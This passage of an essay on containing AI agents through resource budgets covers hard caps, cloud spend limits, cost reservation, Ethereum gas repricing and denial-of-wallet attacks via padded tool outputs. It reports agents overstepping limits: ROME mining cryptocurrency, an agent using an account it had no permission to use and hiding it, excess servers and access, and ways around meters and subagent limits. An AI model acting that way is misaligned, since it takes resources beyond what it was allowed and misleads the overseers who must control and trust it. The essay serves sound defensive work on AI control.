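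A reader objected that the preference for efficient thinking applies only to the agent itself, not its successors, so the agent could build a copy without the preference. The post's author replied that the proposal was meant to reduce the chance of such plans. But by the calculation above, the protection eventually fails if the chance of escape stays constant. Extending the preference to everything the agent creates would require a definition that counts delegated thinking without counting all the thinking people later do. Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* makes the same point about any limit written into an AI, such as a fixed allowance of usable energy. If the definition of a subagent is imperfect, the AI has an incentive to build one that falls just outside it.

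### Who holds the meter

| | Hard budget | Limit in the agent's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | A mechanism outside the agent | The agent, using its own predictions |
| What the operator must know about the agent | Which actions it can take and what they cost | What it wants, and whether training gave it the intended preference |
| Gains that cost nothing | Not counted | Counted if the measure covers them |
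| Reason to get round the limit | Yes, if more resources would help | None, if the preference is right |

An operator can check a bank balance more easily than whether an agent really dislikes having an impact, which favours a hard budget for an agent whose goals nobody understands. A limit built into the agent's preferences is better when the agent can gain power using few resources.

Developers already use both limits on effects and limits on resources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to take extra care over actions with effects that are hard to reverse. It also describes a maximum on the amount of text a model may generate, which is set by the application rather than the model. OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully follow the document, but the maximum applies whether or not a model follows its instructions.

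In the cauldron example, a penalty in the broomstick's goal and a hard budget can support each other. A broomstick that loses 0.001 utility for each bucket aims to use only three, so a budget of 100 doesn't restrict it, and it would gain nothing by tampering with the meter. If the penalty is faulty, the budget still stops the broomstick at 100. The meter can also reveal the fault, because an operator who expected three buckets can investigate when the count reaches ten.

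Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests another way to weaken the motive to tamper. If an AI has an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, developers should consider satisfying it as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously. The AI then has less to gain from undermining their control.

A hard limit on steps would also help with the penalty on thinking. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of escape per step, stopping it after 100 steps limits the total chance to about 10%. This helps little if a copy the agent started elsewhere keeps running, so the budget would have to stop delegated work too.

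## Can a cap stop spending before it happens?

A budget B limits an agent's spending only if something refuses the next purchase in time. Suppose the agent spends at most s dollars an hour, and the stop takes effect d hours after its spending reaches B. Then

total spending ≤ B + s × d.

An agent that spends $300 an hour with a $100 budget can spend $400 in total if it is stopped an hour after reaching the budget, and $7,300 if it is stopped a day after. With a day's delay, the size of the budget hardly affects the total. An operator can reduce the overspending by detecting spending sooner or by slowing it down, for example with a rate limit or a ban on expensive purchases.

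Operators enforce budgets at several layers, and the delay differs greatly between them:

| Layer | What it counts | Who enforces it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox quota | Memory, disk space, processor time | Operating system | At the limit |
| Time limit | Minutes on the clock | The program that started the agent | Almost at once |
| Step limit | Calls to models or tools | The software that connects the model to its tools | Before the next step |
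| Output limit | Text generated in one call | Model provider | During the call |
| Token or dollar budget | Text processed, or its price | Software around the agent | Before a call, or one call late |
| Cloud spending cap | Estimated or billed cost | Cloud provider | Minutes to about a day late |

The layers that act soonest mostly count something other than money.

### Quotas, clocks and step counts

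A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program can reach and use. On Linux, which runs most servers, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can limit all the processes in a sandbox as a group. It can cap their memory and how many run at once, and restrict them to, say, 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. A program can't exceed these limits by ignoring instructions, because the kernel allocates the resources. But the limits on memory and processes are caps on holdings, and the limit on processor time is a rate limit, so none of them is a cumulative budget.

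Linux can also limit cumulative processor time, killing a process once it has used, for example, 3,600 seconds. But each child process starts its own count at zero, so an agent can keep computing by starting new processes. To limit the agent's total, a supervising program has to track the combined processor time of all the agent's processes and kill them when it reaches the budget. If the program checks once a second on a machine with eight processors, the agent can overshoot by about eight processor-seconds.

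A time limit is the simplest cumulative budget to enforce because a clock doesn't depend on anyone else's figures, but an agent can still spend a great deal before time runs out. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's accounting agent repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted record, making more than 15,000 paid calls and running up about 50,000 dollars in charges in under an hour. A one-hour deadline would not have helped, but a limit of 100 calls would have kept the bill to about 333 dollars at the same average price. A deadline also stops only the agent's own process, so a server it has rented elsewhere keeps running until someone shuts it down.

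Developers usually build agents with a framework, ready-made software that connects a model to its tools, and many frameworks can limit the number of steps an agent takes. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested the step limits of three frameworks on an agent stuck in a loop of retries, with a budget of about half a cent. With the wordiest model, the agent overspent by as much as 1,395% of the budget. Khan tested step limits because operators use them to control spending, although they weren't designed for that. They work poorly for this purpose because the price of a step varies and tends to rise as the agent's history grows.

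Providers measure and bill a model's work in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A developer can cap the tokens in each reply, and the provider's servers enforce the cap. But the limit applies only to a single call, so an agent that makes 1,000 calls can use 1,000 times as many tokens.

### Spending limits at the cloud provider

Until recently, cloud companies mostly offered warnings. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind use, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). Customers could set a budget that triggered automatic action, but the trigger relied on the same late data. A free tool that AWS released in 2024 allowed for the delay by sending an email at 80% of the budget and acting at 90%, though some resources continued to incur charges.

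Google moved towards firmer limits in 2026. In March it let developers cap monthly spending on its Gemini API, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). On 28 July it announced a preview of caps on four services, including Gemini and a platform for agents. Nambi (2026) promised in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services would take effect within minutes. The caps were generally available by November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

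According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each spend cap covers one service in one project. Google estimates costs from list prices, ignoring discounts, rather than waiting for the final bill. When the estimate passes the cap, Google blocks new requests, but it lets requests already under way finish and keeps charging for standing resources such as storage. The customer pays for any excess, and Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit. How far below depends on how fast the agent spends. A five-minute delay costs 25 dollars at 300 dollars an hour, but about 4,200 dollars at the accounting agent's rate.

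AWS announced its own spending limits on 16 September 2026, at first for only some customers. AWS describes a limit as the most a customer will pay for a project in a month. When usage reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources. The minimum limit is 20 dollars, or AWS's estimate of likely spending if that is higher. Customers can also choose controls that act earlier, based on a forecast. AWS can block new resources about seven days before a project would reach its limit, and shut down the most expensive ones about four days before. These controls suit costs that rise gradually over weeks, but they may not act in time if an agent can spend a month's allowance in an hour.

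AWS also refers to "usage that was not charged" in its rules for restarting a paused project, which suggests that it doesn't bill for some of the usage above the limit. This protects the customer's money but does less to limit the agent, which may have used more computing than the limit would buy.

Google resets its caps on the first of each month, and AWS's limits are monthly too. Under a monthly cap of 100 dollars, an agent can spend 1,200 dollars in a year, or 200 dollars in two days if it spends one month's allowance on the last day of the month and the next month's allowance the next day. Over a long period, these caps therefore work as rate limits.

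The caps' security also depends on who can change them. Anyone with the right permission can lift a Google cap, and it then won't apply again that month unless they raise the amount. Moving the project to another billing account also removes the cap. An agent that runs with its operator's full permissions might be able to do either. The operator can prevent this by giving the agent an account that can use services but not change billing settings. Google's permissions allow this, and AWS lets only a project's owners manage its limit.

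An automatic stop needs a reliable meter. In July 2026, a fault at AWS raised some customers' displayed costs from a few cents to billions of dollars, as Shanklin (2026) reported in *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*. A stop tied to those estimates would have shut down projects that had spent almost nothing. A meter can also be useless without an automatic stop. Amazon accidentally spent 1.8 million dollars on Anthropic's Claude models for a coding project, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*. If the spending was fairly even, it came to about 12,000 dollars a day, so a stop that ran a day late would still have prevented nearly all of it.

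Some provider limits act in advance. AWS refuses to run a task on its quantum-computing service if the task would exceed the spending limit. The new AWS limits also block the purchase of a web address that the budget can't cover. AWS can work out both prices beforehand, whereas the bill for a server depends on how long it runs.

Providers are still changing these controls. According to the software vendor Torii, OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Torii also points out that Google can't see what a team spends on Claude. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent* that on 1 December AWS announced spending caps for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and a preview of a service that holds agents to rules a company sets.

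### The agent that scanned a hobby network

In May 2026 an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the routing technology behind the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of what followed. The agent said that its user wanted an index of the network and that it had about a week before its AWS key expired.

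According to InfoQ, the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent chose a setup with five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second connection, plus load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

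Nothing in either account suggests that the agent acquired the servers for anything except the scan, but through poor judgement it acquired far more computing power than the task required. Its spending averaged about 272 dollars an hour over the day. A 100-dollar cap that acted five minutes late would have held the total to about 123 dollars, while one that acted 24 hours late would have saved nothing.

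Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends restricting the agent's permissions instead, so that it can launch only small servers. This reduces s in the inequality above, so a late stop does less harm. AWS also logs a server launch within minutes, although the cost can take a day to appear, so an operator can set an alert for launches. These measures also help against thieves. InfoQ describes a three-person agency, whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month, that was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its keys and ran Claude models on its account.

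### Sixty-three overruns

Khan catalogued such failures from public bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The reports came from 21 projects for building or running agents, each with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks or likes. Khan searched them for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns, in which a user reported excess costs. The rest are 28 cases where maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 requests for such controls, and 5 borderline cases.

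The reported losses are modest. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days, and the largest single loss was about $2,150.

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Ever-longer input to the model | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
| Work spread across several agents | 11 |
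| Settings lost on the way to the provider | 6 |
| Expensive images and other media | 6 |

A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. Agreement on these labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Kappa was only 0.44 for the causes in the table, so the counts for each cause are rough. The figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping, so the high kappa doesn't directly support it. Raters found it hardest to tell unfixed bugs from feature requests, and the count of confirmed overruns depends partly on that distinction.

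The catalogue shows that the same problems recur in projects developed independently. It can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for having reported budget trouble, and nobody knows how many runs went well. It also omits closed products, such as the coding tool Cursor, and incidents that companies kept private. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects without first searching for budget trouble and found relevant reports in 12. Only one person classified these reports, and the result measures how many projects had a complaint, not how many runs went over budget. Khan also found no case where someone prevented an overrun before a user paid, but such cases are unlikely to appear in a collection of complaints about overruns.

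### Reserving the cost before the call

Most of the tools that Khan compared either count steps or add up costs after the fact. Suppose an agent has spent 93 cents of a $1 budget and its next call could cost up to 10 cents. A system that adds up costs afterwards allows the call because some money is left, so the total may reach $1.03. Under reservation, the system must set aside 10 cents before the call, and it refuses because only 7 cents remain.

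If the call goes ahead and costs less than the amount reserved, the difference returns to the budget. At every moment, therefore,

costs already settled + reservations outstanding ≤ B.

As long as no call costs more than its reservation, the agent can't exceed B.

Khan tested this with a budget of 2 cents, again on an agent stuck in retries. Five existing tools exceeded the budget in all 30 of their runs. Three limited the number of steps, and two tracked dollars but checked only after each call. Khan's own program, which reserves money in advance, never exceeded the budget. A four-line counter that used the same cost estimates did equally well, so the result came from reserving in advance and not from the rest of Khan's software. The model's output had little randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and provide much less evidence than 30 independent tests would. Khan also ran 160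 sessions at various levels of randomness, and the program never exceeded the budget or mistakenly refused a call. In one test with an even smaller budget, the program stayed within it only by refusing every call.

Reservation can fail when several agents share a budget. Suppose two agents each want to spend 60 cents from a balance of $1. If both read the balance before either subtracts its reservation, both see enough money, and together they spend $1.20. Khan reproduced this error, which programmers call a race, with a carelessly written program that went over budget in all 30 runs. Three carefully written versions did not go over in any run. One of them was an ordinary counter with a lock, which makes each agent finish checking and subtracting before the next one starts.

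Khan's program prevents the mistake differently, using Rust, a programming language that can give a budget a single owner. A program that hands the same budget to two agents won't compile, so the developer finds the error before anything runs. Khan built the careless program to trigger the race, so the 30 out of 30 result doesn't measure how often the race happens in practice, although 11 reports in the catalogue concern work spread across agents. The protection also covers only agents inside one running program, and dividing budgets among agents on different machines needs further rules.

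Reserving too much can stop an agent before it has spent its budget. Khan's standard method estimates the input's length cautiously and reserves about six times the actual cost on average. If every call costs 10 cents and the system reserves 60, an agent with 1 dollar can make five calls before the system refuses the sixth, leaving half the budget unspent. A method that learns from earlier calls typically reserves about twice the cost, which would allow eight calls. Counting the input exactly brings reservations close to the actual cost and would allow nine, but it delays each call by one or two seconds. The unspent amount is always less than one reservation, so it is a small share of a 100-dollar budget. Excess reservations matter more for a company that pays in advance and runs many agents at once. At 1,000 sessions a day costing 50 cents each, the standard method would tie up 3,000 dollars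 to cover 500 dollars of spending.

Reserving too little is more serious. A version of the program with cruder estimates overspent on two of the three providers Khan tried. Even good estimates fail for reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer. Khan notes that providers bill for this hidden text but the cap on output does not limit it, so the system has no reliable maximum to reserve. First guesses have been wrong by a factor of about ten. This is a large gap because many capable agents now run on reasoning models. Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own settings for how much a model reasons, with reservation as a backup. The method also assumes that the provider reports usage and prices correctly.

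### Cutting off work, by accident or on purpose

Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that a service should stop at its spending limit unless the customer has explicitly chosen otherwise. He acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to return errors, but expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

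That is probably right for a website that can start again the next day, but a long task may be worth little if it stops in the middle. An agent organising a conference might pay for the hall and run out of money before inviting any speakers. Stopping can also do permanent damage. One of AWS's optional early controls shuts down expensive AI models by deleting the computing capacity reserved for them. This also deletes the weights of any model the customer has customised, so the customer must train it again. If the customer takes no action within 90 days of a pause, AWS deletes the project's data.

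An attacker can cause such a stop deliberately. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone makes a victim's system use services that the victim pays for. DN42 participants tried a crude form of this on the scanning agent by setting tarpits, which are traps that feed a language model endless text.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied a more efficient attack. An agent calls a malicious tool, which returns a plausible answer padded with extra text and suggests another check. The agent keeps the answer in its history, and the provider charges for the whole history at every later call. If each call starts with P tokens of instructions and each answer adds T tokens, the input over N calls adds up to

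N × P + (N(N − 1)/2) × T.

With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 per answer, doubling the number of calls from 20 to 40 quadruples the total tokens processed, from 400,000 to 1.6 million.

In 243 runs with six families of models, the largest total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. The sums of money were small, with the most expensive attack costing $3.40 and a normal session at most 2.5 cents. The attacker can keep running up the bill if there is no budget, or use up the budget to stop the agent from finishing its work. A cap on each answer or each call isn't enough, because one version of the attack starts with small answers and enlarges them only as far as the agent's safeguards appear to allow.

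Deleting old tool answers would remove the padding but also information the agent needs. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier answers, agents succeeded at 2 after deletion. When the system compressed the answers instead, they succeeded at 10 with one provider's model and 11 with another's. Zhang and colleagues combine compression with limits on the input's size, its growth, the number of further rounds, and total spending. A program outside the model checks these limits before returning any tool's answer to the model. The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks under three settings, and the limits contained every one. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, however, so this is weaker evidence than a test against a live attacker.

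Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks under a rule that releases more money as a task progresses, and 13 under a fixed cap of 10 cents. The sample is small and covers one model, but the gap suggests that a tight fixed cap can stop a lot of useful work. The progress rule is less attractive as a limit on power because, without a firm ceiling as well, an agent that keeps making progress, or appears to, can keep earning a larger budget.

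*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by not letting the agent judge its own progress. A trusted program, the host, divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks before work begins. Each subtask receives one allocation of tokens, which the agent can't renew by retrying or changing its plan. The host checks an independent source, such as a shop's order records, to confirm that a subtask is complete before it releases tokens for anything that depends on it. Every call to a model or tool goes through a gateway, which reserves the most tokens the call could use, makes the call, and then adjusts the reservation to match actual use.

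If the agent uses up its budget for one subtask, the host can let it continue with tokens from a shared recovery pool that never refills. With ten subtasks of 20,000 tokens each and a pool of 50,000, the agent can use at most 250,000 tokens, however many errors an attacker feeds it. An attacker could still drain the pool and halt the task, and Chen and colleagues don't guarantee recovery. In their experiments, the framework limited token use and preserved performance on normal tasks.

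These defences are still rare. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools. Only 71 contained any visible safeguard of the four kinds they looked for, and none contained all four.

The defences in both papers protect an agent against outsiders, whereas a resource-seeking agent would itself look for ways around the budget. Some of these defences would still work. In Chen and colleagues' design, the host keeps the budget records and the credentials for paid services out of the agent's reach, so the agent can't simply decide to spend more. But they assume that nothing bypasses the gateway, and they leave out side effects that the host can't observe, which could include computing on somebody else's server.

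## What the meter leaves out

Even a gateway that always enforces an agent's budget limits only the spending that passes through it. The u terms in the bookkeeping inequality represent the agent's other gains.

Some useful things aren't metered. An agent organising a conference might receive a password to the venue's booking system, learn which sponsors are short of money, win a supplier's goodwill, or use a free service that runs on someone else's machines.

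In other cases a meter exists but counts a poor stand-in for what the operator cares about:

| The meter counts | As a stand-in for | How the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Computation | A command of 50 tokens can start a program that runs for a week |
| Dollars | Influence | A free post can reach a million people |
| Actions | Their effects | One action can rename a file or delete a thousand |

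This problem remains even if the meter counts every token correctly.

A single formula covers both faults. Let p_j be what the meter charges for action j, w_j what the action really uses, and n_j the number of times the agent takes it. The budget guarantees only that Σ n_j p_j ≤ B, so

real use = Σ n_j w_j ≤ B × (the largest value of w_j/p_j).

If the meter records at least half of what every action really uses, real use can't exceed 2B. If it records only a tenth of what just one action uses, the limit rises to 10B, however accurately it measures the others. For an unmetered resource, p_j is zero and the budget doesn't limit its use.

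### How a tight budget can raise the total cost

An agent can end up relying on an underpriced resource just by trying to score as many points as it can, without intending to evade its budget. Suppose the conference agent has to translate 100 abstracts. A commercial program costs 1 dollar per abstract and produces a translation worth 1 point. A university's free service produces one worth 0.8 points. Using it costs the agent 10 cents in computing, and costs the university 2 dollars that no budget records.

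| Budget | Commercial translations | University translations | Points | Cost to the university | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | $0 | $100 |
| $55 | 50 | 50 | 90 | $100 | $155 |
| $10 | 0 | 100 | 80 | $200 | $210 |

Cutting the budget from 100 dollars to 10 reduces the operator's bill by 90% but more than doubles the total cost, because the university now pays for nearly everything. The agent doesn't have to know that the university pays anything. Like the agent in the bandit example, it favours whatever gives the most reward for its metered cost, and a tighter budget makes that ratio matter more.

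### Ethereum's gas

Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared ledger, has had a hard budget on computation for more than ten years. Every computer in the network runs the programs, called contracts, that users submit. Each basic operation uses an amount of gas, the unit in which the network measures computation. A user attaches a gas budget to each transaction, and the program halts if the remaining gas doesn't cover its next operation. Each block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together, also has a gas limit.

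In September 2016, attackers slowed the Ethereum network without breaking any of these rules. Buterin (2016), one of Ethereum's founders, reported in *Transaction spam attack* that they repeatedly used an operation that looks up the size of another contract's code. The operation cost only 20 gas but made every computer on the network fetch data from its disk. Some blocks needed about 50,000 fetches and took 20 to 60 seconds to check, and the network produced new blocks at between a third and a half of its usual rate.

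The first response was to shrink the budget. Buterin asked the operators of the network's computers to cut the block limit by about two-thirds, to 1.5 million gas. After another attack in October, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) recommended a limit of 500,000. These cuts reduced the damage an attacker could do with each block, but also reduced honest users' capacity by the same proportion.

The lasting remedy was to correct the prices. Two days after the September attack, Buterin (2016), in *Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations*, proposed new ones, also known as EIP-150 (EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal):

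| Operation | Old price in gas | New price in gas |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| Look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| Call another contract | 40 | 700 |
| Delete a contract | 0 | 5,000 |

Buterin chose the prices so that checking a block would require reading at most about 8 megabytes of data. The proposal also raised the recommended block limit to 5.5 million gas, so that ordinary contracts could run about as often as before. A block of that size could hold 275,000 of the attackers' lookups at the old price and about 7,900 at the new one, a cut of 97%.

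Repricing would have broken many contracts that relied on a call costing exactly 40 gas, so the proposal also had to change how one contract passes gas to another. The attacks had also left many empty accounts, which the Ethereum Foundation planned to remove with a second rule change.

Further corrections followed. In *EIP-160*, Buterin (2016) cited benchmarks showing that raising a number to a power was underpriced by a factor of about four to eight. In *EIP-170*, Buterin (2016) proposed a hard cap on contract size. Under *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes*, a program pays more to read a piece of data for the first time in a transaction than to read it again.

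A price that is right at first can also become wrong. *EIP-1884* (Swende, 2019) found that the ledger's growth had made some operations more demanding than when developers set their prices. The original price of hashing, an operation that computes a short fingerprint of some data, reflected the time it takes on an ordinary processor. Some newer systems instead produce a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, and *EIP-7667* (Buterin, 2024) calls hashing "very underpriced" for these systems. Nine years after the attacks, *EVM resources and gas costs* (Silva, 2025) still found basic computation priced too high and some built-in functions priced too low. A proposal on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site would raise the price of changing a stored value from 2,800 gas to 10,000.

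### Saving cheap gas for later

Ethereum also had trouble with the gas refunds it gave users to encourage them to delete stored data. Buterin and Swende (2021) write in *EIP-3529* that clearing a stored value earned a refund of 15,000 gas, while reading and changing it used about 5,000. The user gained the other 10,000 and could use it for something else in the same transaction.

Users pay for gas with money, and the price varies with demand. If a unit of gas costs 1 cent at night and 10 cents during the day, storing a value at night uses 22,100 gas and costs 221 dollars. Clearing it during the day then saves 10,000 gas, worth 1,000 dollars. Users packaged this trick into "gas tokens". Buterin and Swende compared the stored data to a battery and complained that the tokens were swelling the ledger.

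Refunds also weakened the limit on each block, because the network used net accounting and subtracted refunds from the gas a block had used. If refunds can return a share f of the gas used, a block with limit L can contain up to

L/(1 − f)

of real work. The maximum share was one half, so a block could hold nearly twice its limit. EIP-3529 cut the share to one fifth, which brings the maximum down to 1.25L. It also cut the refund for clearing a value from 15,000 to 4,800 gas, slightly less than the cost of clearing it, so gas tokens became worthless.

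Two drafts would go further. *EIP-3298* (Buterin, Swende and Brouwer, 2021) would remove the refund for clearing stored data. *EIP-7778* (Adams and Wahrstätter, 2024) would ignore refunds when applying the block limit but leave users' costs unchanged. The limit would then apply to gross use while users still paid for net use, much like the separate cap on total outlays for the trading agent.

Ethereum is unusually easy to meter, because its programs can use only a fixed list of operations and engineers can time each one on a test machine. They still had to keep correcting the prices for years. The attackers in 2016 meant to do harm, so their success doesn't show how quickly an agent that is just trying to do its job would find a bad price. The gas tokens are better evidence. Buterin and Swende report that automated trading programs often used gas tokens or similar schemes, and the purpose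 was just to lower costs.

### The model that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report by the team that built ROME, an open-source model for agents that write and run code. The team trained ROME with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and ran its attempts in sandboxes. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations.

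The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and the developers found in the logs that the model itself had started the steps that led to it. ROME had diverted some of the team's graphics processors to mining. In one case it had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which can let someone in past a firewall. The prompts contained no instruction to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

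A budget of processor hours would have counted the hours spent on mining, but it wouldn't have shown that they were being turned into money. The developers got their first warning from the firewall, not their training metrics. Their sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access, but it isn't clear how strict the settings were at the time.

The developers describe the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of training. They have good evidence that the model, rather than an outside intruder, started the mining, but much weaker evidence that the mining was instrumental. A model that mined as a means to its goal would have to expect the money to help. The team reports no such reasoning and no attempt to spend the proceeds, and money seems unlikely to have helped with tasks that didn't need any. ROME may have been repeating something from its training data, or trying commands more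 or less at random. The team also doesn't report how many episodes were affected or whether the mining became more frequent, as we would expect if training was rewarding it.

The motive is clearer in a case from 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, OpenAI reported that a coding agent using its GPT-5.6 Sol model had to install contracts on an Ethereum test network but didn't have enough funds for the gas fees. The agent took the funds from an account it had no permission to use, finished the task and didn't report what it had done. Test-network coins have no monetary value, so nobody lost money. The gas budget worked as designed, blocking transactions the agent couldn't fund, but the agent got round it by using somebody else's account.

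### How often models take more than they need

These incidents don't show how common such behaviour is. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tried to measure how often models take more access or resources than a task requires. They gave each model control of a sandboxed Linux computer. In one task, the model has to create a user who can read certain log files. A model that also gives itself permanent administrator rights has taken more access than the task requires.

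Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Seven models completed ten runs under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Some instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it failed too many tests, and some included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Another language model then read each record, including the tested model's stated reasons, and flagged anything excessive.

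It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. After a statistical correction for the judge's errors, the rates were:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

The highest rate probably overstates the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started the next task in its queue without waiting for instructions, and Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination. On a separate score for acquiring resources, the seven models averaged 0.87%, with GPT-5 mini highest at 3.7%. The low rates don't seem to result from the judge missing obvious cases, since it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power.

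Threatening the models with termination didn't raise the rate. The judge flagged 1% of tasks under the threat alone, compared with 2% under neither the threat nor the warning. The rate varied more with task length. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This could mean that models seek more access when they get stuck, although Azarm and colleagues think hallucination may explain the pattern in Gemini.

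Even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent took too much in 1.4% of tasks, independently each time, it would have about a 76% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks. The true rate may also be higher than the study found. The judge ignored unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, and the reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks it had passed. The tests were short compared with the work agents now do, and the developers have since released stronger models.

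Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert, with an agreed code, telling them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it. This suspicion had some basis, since the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, but a hard budget does not depend on the model accepting an instruction to stop.

### Whether models can obtain money and computers

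A model that tries to gather resources may still fail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

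The models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and keeping their access. A model would need those later steps to copy itself, but the earlier ones may be enough for it to exceed its resource budget. The tests are simpler than the real tasks, however, and the institute had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

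Those results are more than a year old, and models have since become much better at some ways of obtaining money. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* describes tests in which models tried to take funds from Ethereum contracts with security flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72.2% of the tasks, up from 31.9% for GPT-5 six months earlier. These were test contracts, and the models were following instructions, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's real systems during an evaluation.

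An operator using the bookkeeping inequality therefore can't assume that each u is small, like the 3 dollars' worth of free computing in the earlier example. In a single step, an agent with these skills could gain as much as the contents of the most valuable badly protected account it can reach, and halving its budget doesn't reduce that amount.

### Wider meters, better prices and approved lists

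One remedy is to also count the passwords an agent acquires, the outside computers it contacts and the programs it leaves running. These have no common unit, so they are hard to combine into one budget and work better as alarms. For example, an operator could pause the agent whenever it obtains a new password, until someone has checked why. ROME's developers learned of the mining from an alarm of this kind, but only after it had started.

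Another remedy is to correct the prices. In the translation example, the operator could charge the agent 2.10 dollars for using the university's service, to include the university's costs. With a budget of 55 dollars, the agent would then buy 55 commercial translations and not use the university's service. The total cost would fall from 155 dollars to 55, and the agent's score from 90 points to 55. More generally, if every price is at least 1/k of the real cost, real use can't exceed kB. An operator who is unsure of a cost can set the price high, though this prevents some useful work.

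Ethereum's engineers could find the right prices by timing operations and counting bytes, but nobody can price a supplier's goodwill that way. For such things, a cap on quantity is more practical than a price, much as EIP-170 capped the size of contracts. An operator can limit a conference agent to 200 emails without deciding what an email is worth, although the limit still uses the number of actions as a proxy for their effects.

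Both remedies cover only resources the operator has thought of. An approved list instead refuses everything that isn't on it. The conference agent might be allowed only one email account, one payment card, the commercial translation program and a list of 20 venues. It then couldn't use the university's service, even if the operator had never heard of that service. Ethereum combines a list with prices, since a program can use only the listed operations and nearly all of them cost gas.

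An approved list, with prices or quantity caps on its items, is probably the best of the three for an agent with a narrow job. It is less suitable for an agent that has to explore, because an agent limited to 20 venues can't discover a cheaper one that isn't on the list.

Even a well-enforced list can't remove the u's entirely, because approved resources also bring gains. The conference agent needs its email account to do its job, but it can also use the account to befriend a supplier or persuade someone to send it a password. It can learn a great deal from the messages it has to read, too. A meter could record that the agent read 40 emails, but not that one of them contained instructions for approving payments.

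## Do budgets hold when agents split, delegate or pool them?

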